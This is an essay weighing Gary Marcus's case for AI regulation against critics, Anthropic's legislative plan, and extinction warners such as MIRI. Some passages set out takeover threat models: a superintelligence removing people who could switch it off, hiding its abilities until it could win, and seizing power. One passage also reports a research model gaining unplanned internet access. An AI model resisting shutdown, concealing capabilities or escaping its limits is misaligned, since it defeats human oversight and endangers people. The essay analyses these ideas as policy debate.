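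Marcus goes too far when he says that liability is "pointless" without the right regulation. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide proceed, partly under ordinary product-liability law. The companies she sued agreed to settle the following January, before a verdict, but the lawsuit had put pressure on them under existing law.

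The European Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but a separate directive extends the ordinary rules on defective products to software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers injury, damage to property and lost data, but not damage to a person's reputation, so it would not help a falsely accused professor.

### An agency and its critics

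Marcus calls a new agency "the single best thing that Congress could do", mainly because it could act faster than Congress. He told Hendrix that Congress cannot write a new law for every model, just as senators do not study the trial results when a drug such as Wegovy comes out. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has trained staff for that and brings in outside experts. Marcus praised the Federal Trade Commission, which polices fraud, but thought that ten people in ten agencies, each giving AI a little attention, could not keep up with it.

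Marcus did not expect Congress to act soon, because a new agency would take jurisdiction from existing ones. At the end of 2026, the United States still has no agency with general authority to keep an unsafe model off the market. The EU comes closer with its AI Office, part of the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models.

Hawley's warning about capture is awkward for Marcus, who himself says lobbyists often co-opt Washington. If they do, they will try to co-opt a new agency too. His safeguards are independent scientists and several layers of oversight. The layers should help, because a company would have to win over several bodies, though they also add cost and delay. Independence is harder to guarantee because much of the field's expertise and most of its money are in the industry. Hawley no longer treats lawsuits as a substitute for regulation. According to Marcus,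 he now supports both and has put forward a bipartisan framework.

In his Washington Free Beacon review, Rosen argued that the largest AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from smaller competitors. He would rather have industry associations, with members of different sizes, write independent and enforceable guidelines. Such associations could probably respond faster than Congress and would know the technology well. But if large companies would use public rules to shut out rivals, as he argues, they could use an association's rules in the same way, with less scrutiny from voters. An association also has little power over a company that refuses to join.

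Jeremy Ray Jewell argues in *Book Commentary* that the kind of regulation Marcus wants would in practice disenfranchise ordinary people further. Many of them download pirated software, share their code freely and give up privacy for convenience, so he expects moral appeals about stolen data to fail or backfire. He also thinks copyright law already serves the powerful few, and that a fair settlement would give everyone access to training data and the education to use it.

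Jewell's objection is partly persuasive on data rights, because a licensing payment may never reach the author if a large publisher owns the copyright in a book. It is much less persuasive on liability or privacy, where new laws would give the law professor, or a teenager whose classmates made a fake nude of her, protection that they now lack. Jewell's point about apathy is stronger. Marcus writes that the vast majority of Americans want serious regulation of AI, but people can want something without voting on it, and Jewell asks how often anyone mentioned the dangers of AI in the 2024 presidential campaign. Marcus partly conceded this when he told Hendrix that politicians would have to learn that voters care about technology policy as much as immigration or the economy, and that he was "not super optimistic".

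### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for binding rules on his own industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI, and measures to pace development as a whole. He suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and giving the government authority to block training or releases. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

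Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. For example, a $5 million audit would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $5 billion in revenue, but all of it at a start-up with $5 million. How much this matters depends on which companies the law covers. Lawfare noted that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should go easier on small companies that are not at the frontier.

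A badly drafted law could still catch small developers. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks criticised a bill in October that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. As computing power gets cheaper, more start-ups would cross that fixed threshold. Legislators can avoid this by also setting a revenue threshold. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. But exempting small developers carries a risk, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen point out.

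Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the idea of a plot, observing that the heads of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies and that independent experts are just as worried. This is good evidence that Amodei means what he says, but a sincere executive can still write rules that favour his company. A rule that slowed every company equally would leave the leader in front, and Anthropic was arguably the leader. But a power to block training would fall most heavily on companies at the frontier, including Anthropic, so it would be an odd request if the aim were only to hurt small rivals.

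Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had made a different objection to Amodei's first essay in September. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November plan partly answers this by asking for legal force, and Anthropic had already proposed fines tied to global revenue in June. Karpf's other point, that the industry cannot be trusted to rein itself in, still applies to the drafting. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation, but not designed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

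Amodei's five-element plan overlaps with Marcus's demands for independent and layered oversight but, more notably, omits his demands on data rights, privacy and compensation for people whom AI has harmed. A company that drafts the law can influence which problems the law addresses, even if every clause is sensible. For now, though, inertia is the greater of the two obstacles Marcus identifies, because Congress has enacted neither Amodei's plan nor a stricter one.

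## How Marcus differs from extinction warners and other critics of hype

Most of Marcus's demands deal with harms that are already happening. Other critics of the AI industry have different priorities because they disagree with him about how capable the technology is and what it threatens. These disagreements were clear by March 2023, when he signed an open letter that several of those critics attacked.

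### The pause letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the letter on 22 March 2023. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, but no leading company stopped.

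The letter combined the fear that machines would flood the public with propaganda with the quite different fear that people would build nonhuman minds that might one day replace humanity. Marcus told Reuters that the letter wasn't perfect but "the spirit is right", and complained that the big companies were becoming more secretive. In an essay that month, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he explained that his immediate worry was mediocre AI that was unreliable and very widely used, not superintelligence.

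Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about extinction for two decades, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the letter misleading. They thought its science-fiction dangers distracted from real ones, such as people relying on inaccurate tools.

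The sharpest reply came from the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of language models in support, but they said the letter fed hype with its talk of "powerful digital minds". The harms they cared about were the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated material.

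Their criticism applies more to the letter than to Marcus, who had signed it for reasons fairly close to theirs. But the public read the letter and mostly did not read his essay, so his signature gave credibility to fears he didn't share.

### Four views of AI

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything, including science and war. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that because engineers train modern AI rather than design it, they can't choose its goals directly or check which goals it has picked up. It adds that an AI that is good at long, difficult tasks must also keep pursuing its objective when something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, not because it hates the opponent. In the same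 way, a superintelligence with almost any goal would have reason to remove people who might switch it off. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively.

Narayanan and Kapoor are much calmer. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024) they save their harshest criticism for predictive AI, software sold as able to forecast which defendant will reoffend or which applicant will do well in a job. They consider generative AI useful but immature and oversold. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They argue that even when laboratories invent methods quickly, hospitals and law firms adopt them slowly, which gives society time to adapt.

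In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the label "AI" as marketing. They call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and argue that people who predict paradise and people who predict doom share a mistaken belief that a machine mind is coming. They are most concerned with how employers and governments use the products, for example to make jobs worse or to replace a public service with a chatbot.

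| | How capable is AI? | Which harm matters most? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Powerful but unreliable | Disinformation, cybercrime and catastrophes short of extinction | Regulate, pause the riskiest systems, fund a different kind of AI |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | On course to surpass people, perhaps soon | Human extinction | Halt development worldwide until it can be done safely |
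| Narayanan and Kapoor | Useful and improving, but slow to change society | Faulty tools, misuse, inequality | Make institutions more resilient and regulate particular uses |
| Bender and Hanna | Text imitation sold as intelligence | Worse jobs, surveillance, poorer public services | Refuse and ridicule the products, strengthen workers' rights |

The mathematical proofs and long software tasks that AI models completed in 2026 are hardest to reconcile with Bender and Hanna's account of the technology, although a chatbot can make a job worse even if another model can prove theorems. These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less, because it depends on slow adoption.

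Marcus agrees with Bender and Hanna about many present harms, but he wants AI to succeed and they see little in the project worth saving. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about when to act. He wants independent scientists to examine models before release, while they argue that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from innocent ones. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they would put the defences in email filters and browsers. They also oppose licensing, which they expect to concentrate the industry further. Their approach works well for gradual, repairable harms, but Marcus has the better case where a single release could do irreversible damage, particularly with models that anyone can download.

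### Whether AI could kill everyone

Marcus writes in *Taming Silicon Valley*, "I doubt that we will see AI cause ..." (quoted in eWeek). He gave his reasons a year later, when he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares for the Times Literary Supplement. He advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss," in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, a short post announcing the review. His main argument, which he summarised in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), is that humans are too widely spread, too genetically diverse and too resilient to be wiped out. He argues that if machines tried to take over, people would fight back and might take casualties, but some would survive.

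This is a good argument about wars and epidemics. Genetic variation means that a disease rarely kills everyone it infects, and distance protects remote islands from many dangers. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* reports that participants in a forecasting tournament similarly argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult.

MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, answers by imagining a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, which would give them about two hundred years of thinking every week. Experiments would slow the superintelligence down, but probably not enough to save its opponents. It would conceal its abilities until it could win. Afterwards it could kill the survivors without trying to, because self-replicating factories might give off enough heat and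 waste to make the whole Earth, including remote islands, uninhabitable within months.

Some researchers who take AI takeover seriously still doubt that it would kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent if hostile or indifferent AI seizes power, and expects about half of all people to die. Most of the extinction risk, 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion. The estimate isn't higher because keeping humans alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use, so even a very slight preference for human survival might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the online *Resources for Chapter 5* of their book that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount.

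Redwood's numbers are guesses, and its author describes the notes as low-effort, but the reasoning reveals a gap in Marcus's argument. The author agrees with Marcus that extinction is not the most likely result, but expects people to survive mainly because the AI spares them. Their own resilience does little once they have lost. Marcus has shown that humanity would be hard to kill in a fight, but not that it could survive on a planet that an indifferent superintelligence was rebuilding.

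His argument is stronger on whether anyone will build such a thing soon. In the book he complained that no company had given a plausible, concrete scenario for imminent doom. MIRI considers the details impossible to predict, just as an amateur playing Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing how. The comparison is reasonable if the world is enough like a chessboard. But Stockfish plays by fixed rules with every piece in view, while an AI trying to conquer the world would have to discover many of the rules through slow experiments, with people watching.

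### "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high"

"P(doom)" is AI slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Marcus invented a companion term in September 2026 when he wrote, "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high." He gave no figure for either. His examples of what might happen were pathogens made with AI, wars that AI-generated disinformation starts or worsens, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. Any of these could kill many people while leaving most of humanity alive.

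The slogan makes his position sound further from the extinction warners' than it is. The term "existential risk" usually covers a permanent loss of control over humanity's future as well as extinction, so an inescapable dystopia would count. But most of Marcus's examples are disasters from which the world might recover, and he does not say how likely he thinks a permanent one is.

### A bill and a boycott

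Marcus opposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, the day Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). According to a summary he reproduced, the bill would pause AI development in the United States and ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, with 20 years in prison for violators.

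Marcus could accept a temporary pause, perhaps for years, but he thought a permanent ban by one country was too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also thought the bill neglected current harms and was naive about measurement. The measurement concern is serious because models already outdo nearly everyone at some mathematics but fail at judgements that people find easy, so much would depend on which tests the government chose. Marcus also feared that authoritarians would manipulate the rules.

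Marcus preferred wording from Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute behind the 2023 letter. Under Aguirre's proposal, companies could keep developing narrow tools and weaker systems. They could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control them. Marcus liked this because it gives companies a standard to meet, whereas only Congress could lift a ban. In practice the two might have the same effect for a long time, since Marcus himself says nobody knows how to meet the standard.

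Yudkowsky and Soares do not want a permanent ban either. They write that humanity should build superintelligence someday, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from their book's online supplement. But MIRI thinks the necessary research could take several generations, and it wants a worldwide ban in the meantime. Transformer's *Book Review* describes demands for chip monitoring, a ban on publishing some research and treaties backed by force. Collier reports in *More Was Possible* that the proposed limit is eight top chips. Marcus has never asked for measures this drastic.

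Six days after rejecting the bill, however, Marcus called for a public boycott of generative AI. He wrote that the leading companies were, by their own admission, doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent or a plan. He had been optimistic when he testified in 2023, but Congress had since put nothing substantial to a vote, and he had "lost faith" in the government. He wanted companies to stop building, or at least deploying, "incorrigible AI". AI safety researchers usually call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off, but Marcus uses "incorrigible" more loosely for any AI that people can't trust to follow human values. He answered the objection that China would carry on by saying it was time to make a deal with China.

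In the book's epilogue, Marcus proposed a boycott with a narrower purpose, asking readers to avoid companies that did not pay or protect the artists and writers whose work they used. When he discussed it with Hendrix, he suggested switching to smaller companies with cleaner records, even if their image generators were worse. He already had wider reasons for a boycott, including discrimination and cybercrime, and thought that six months without generative AI would have an "amazing" effect on the industry. He said he did not use generative AI himself and had written the book without it.

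| | The book's boycott (2024) | The September 2026 boycott |
|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | Companies don't pay creators | Companies are building dangerous systems without a plan |
| What to avoid | Products from companies that don't respect creators' rights | Generative AI |
| When it could end | When companies pay for the work they use | When AI is reliable and trustworthy |

A company could end the first boycott by signing licences, but it might not know how to end the second. People would also lose more now by giving up these products. In 2024 Marcus could ask how many people really needed a chatbot. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026), from October, he acknowledged that friends had got a lot out of generative AI, mainly for coding. A boycott by careful users would not deter the criminals and propagandists whose misuse of AI worries him most, though it might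 reduce the money available for new models.

The extinction warners ask less of ordinary users than Marcus does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, would halt dangerous advances but keep current, safe applications available. The extinction warners fear what comes after today's chatbots, while Marcus also objects to the current ones.

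His emphasis has changed since the book, in which he wrote that he did not think people should stop building AI. By October 2026 he thought it was "not hard" to argue that generative AI had been a net detriment to society. He cited fake pornography, phishing, surveillance and a wave of hacking as harms, but admitted the effects on jobs had been milder than some people expected. However, he has wanted a pause since 2023, when he signed a letter calling for one, and he still opposes a permanent ban.

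### How an unreliable system can be dangerous

Marcus argues that AI is dangerous because it is too unreliable and people are giving it too much power to act, not because it is "too smart". When a chatbot invents a fact, the reader has a chance to notice, but an agent that can run commands may delete a company's files before anyone has read its reasoning. The same error rate does more damage when a system has more access, so Marcus can consistently call AI both feeble and a threat to civilisation.

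This answer explains accidents much better than attacks. Someone breaking into a computer needs a capable tool but can tolerate an unreliable one, because a failed attempt does the attacker little harm and software can try a thousand times to succeed once. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found something similar in the hacking wave of autumn 2026. It saw nothing novel in the attacks, CyberScoop reported in November, only that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Making a dangerous pathogen also takes competence. Two of Marcus's examples of catastrophe therefore depend partly on AI being good at something, and "too unreliable, not too smart" does not explain them.

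It also weakens his remedy. He wants to put determinism first, so that a system always gives the same output for the same input, and he points out that no search engine has ever hacked a website on its own. But search engines have never had the access needed to run such an attack, and that may explain their record as much as their design does. A deterministic program can also give the same wrong answer every time. Limiting what an AI system can access would protect people whether its mistakes or its abilities turn out to be the greater danger.

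### Whether warnings of doom are a distraction

Marcus treats executives' warnings of extinction largely as a sales technique. In the excerpt in Fortune, he argues that these warnings make AI sound smarter than it is, which lifts share prices and keeps attention off misinformation and other harms the companies can't fix. His evidence is that dozens of technology leaders signed a statement in May 2023 warning of extinction, yet none "appears to have slowed down one bit". He told Hendrix that Dario Amodei might be "the worst culprit", because Amodei had said AGI might kill everyone within three years and had done nothing to slow the race.

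Bender and Gebru had made much the same charge against the letter Marcus signed. The charge doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who have no AI model to sell. They criticise the companies as harshly as Marcus does, and MIRI uses his phrase "fig leaf" for the industry's work on controlling superintelligence.

In September 2026, however, Marcus based his case for a boycott partly on the fears of people inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had written that he saw a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, and that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic and insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt. Coxon said executives often sounded calmer in the press than in private.

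In *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus found Coxon's account plausible and disconcerting, but wrote that Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon and had said too little about current harms. In the boycott article he allowed that some of the warnings might be marketing, but he took from them the admission that nobody had a plan. He had already said in the book that the companies had no real solution for future AI. Such an admission deserves more trust than a boast about power, because it makes the company look worse. His earlier and later positions are compatible, but Coxon's account still counts against the book's suggestion that leaders play up the danger for effect.

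The companies' conduct in 2026 is a better test, since Marcus had stressed their failure to slow down. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training, Axios reported. Its November document *Managing frontier AI risk* described a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

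Some companies have now slowed down, and Amodei, whom Marcus singled out, has accepted the longest of these delays. Companies that talked about danger only as advertising would have little reason to hold up their own products. But the delays are small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's training delay and found it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. OpenAI's September pause followed a specific failure, so it is weaker evidence of long-held fear than an unforced delay would be.

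Even sincere warnings can distract people, but survey experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025 found no sign that reading about extinction did so. Among more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, those who read about extinction became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence against Marcus's claim as it applies to the public, but he was also talking about governments, which have limited time and hear from companies far more often than survey participants do. Amodei's legislative plan, which leaves out data rights and compensation, fits his complaint better than the survey does. Similarly, Anthropic's hold on releases does address misuse, which is already hurting people, but neither company has stopped training because it had not paid the authors whose books it used.
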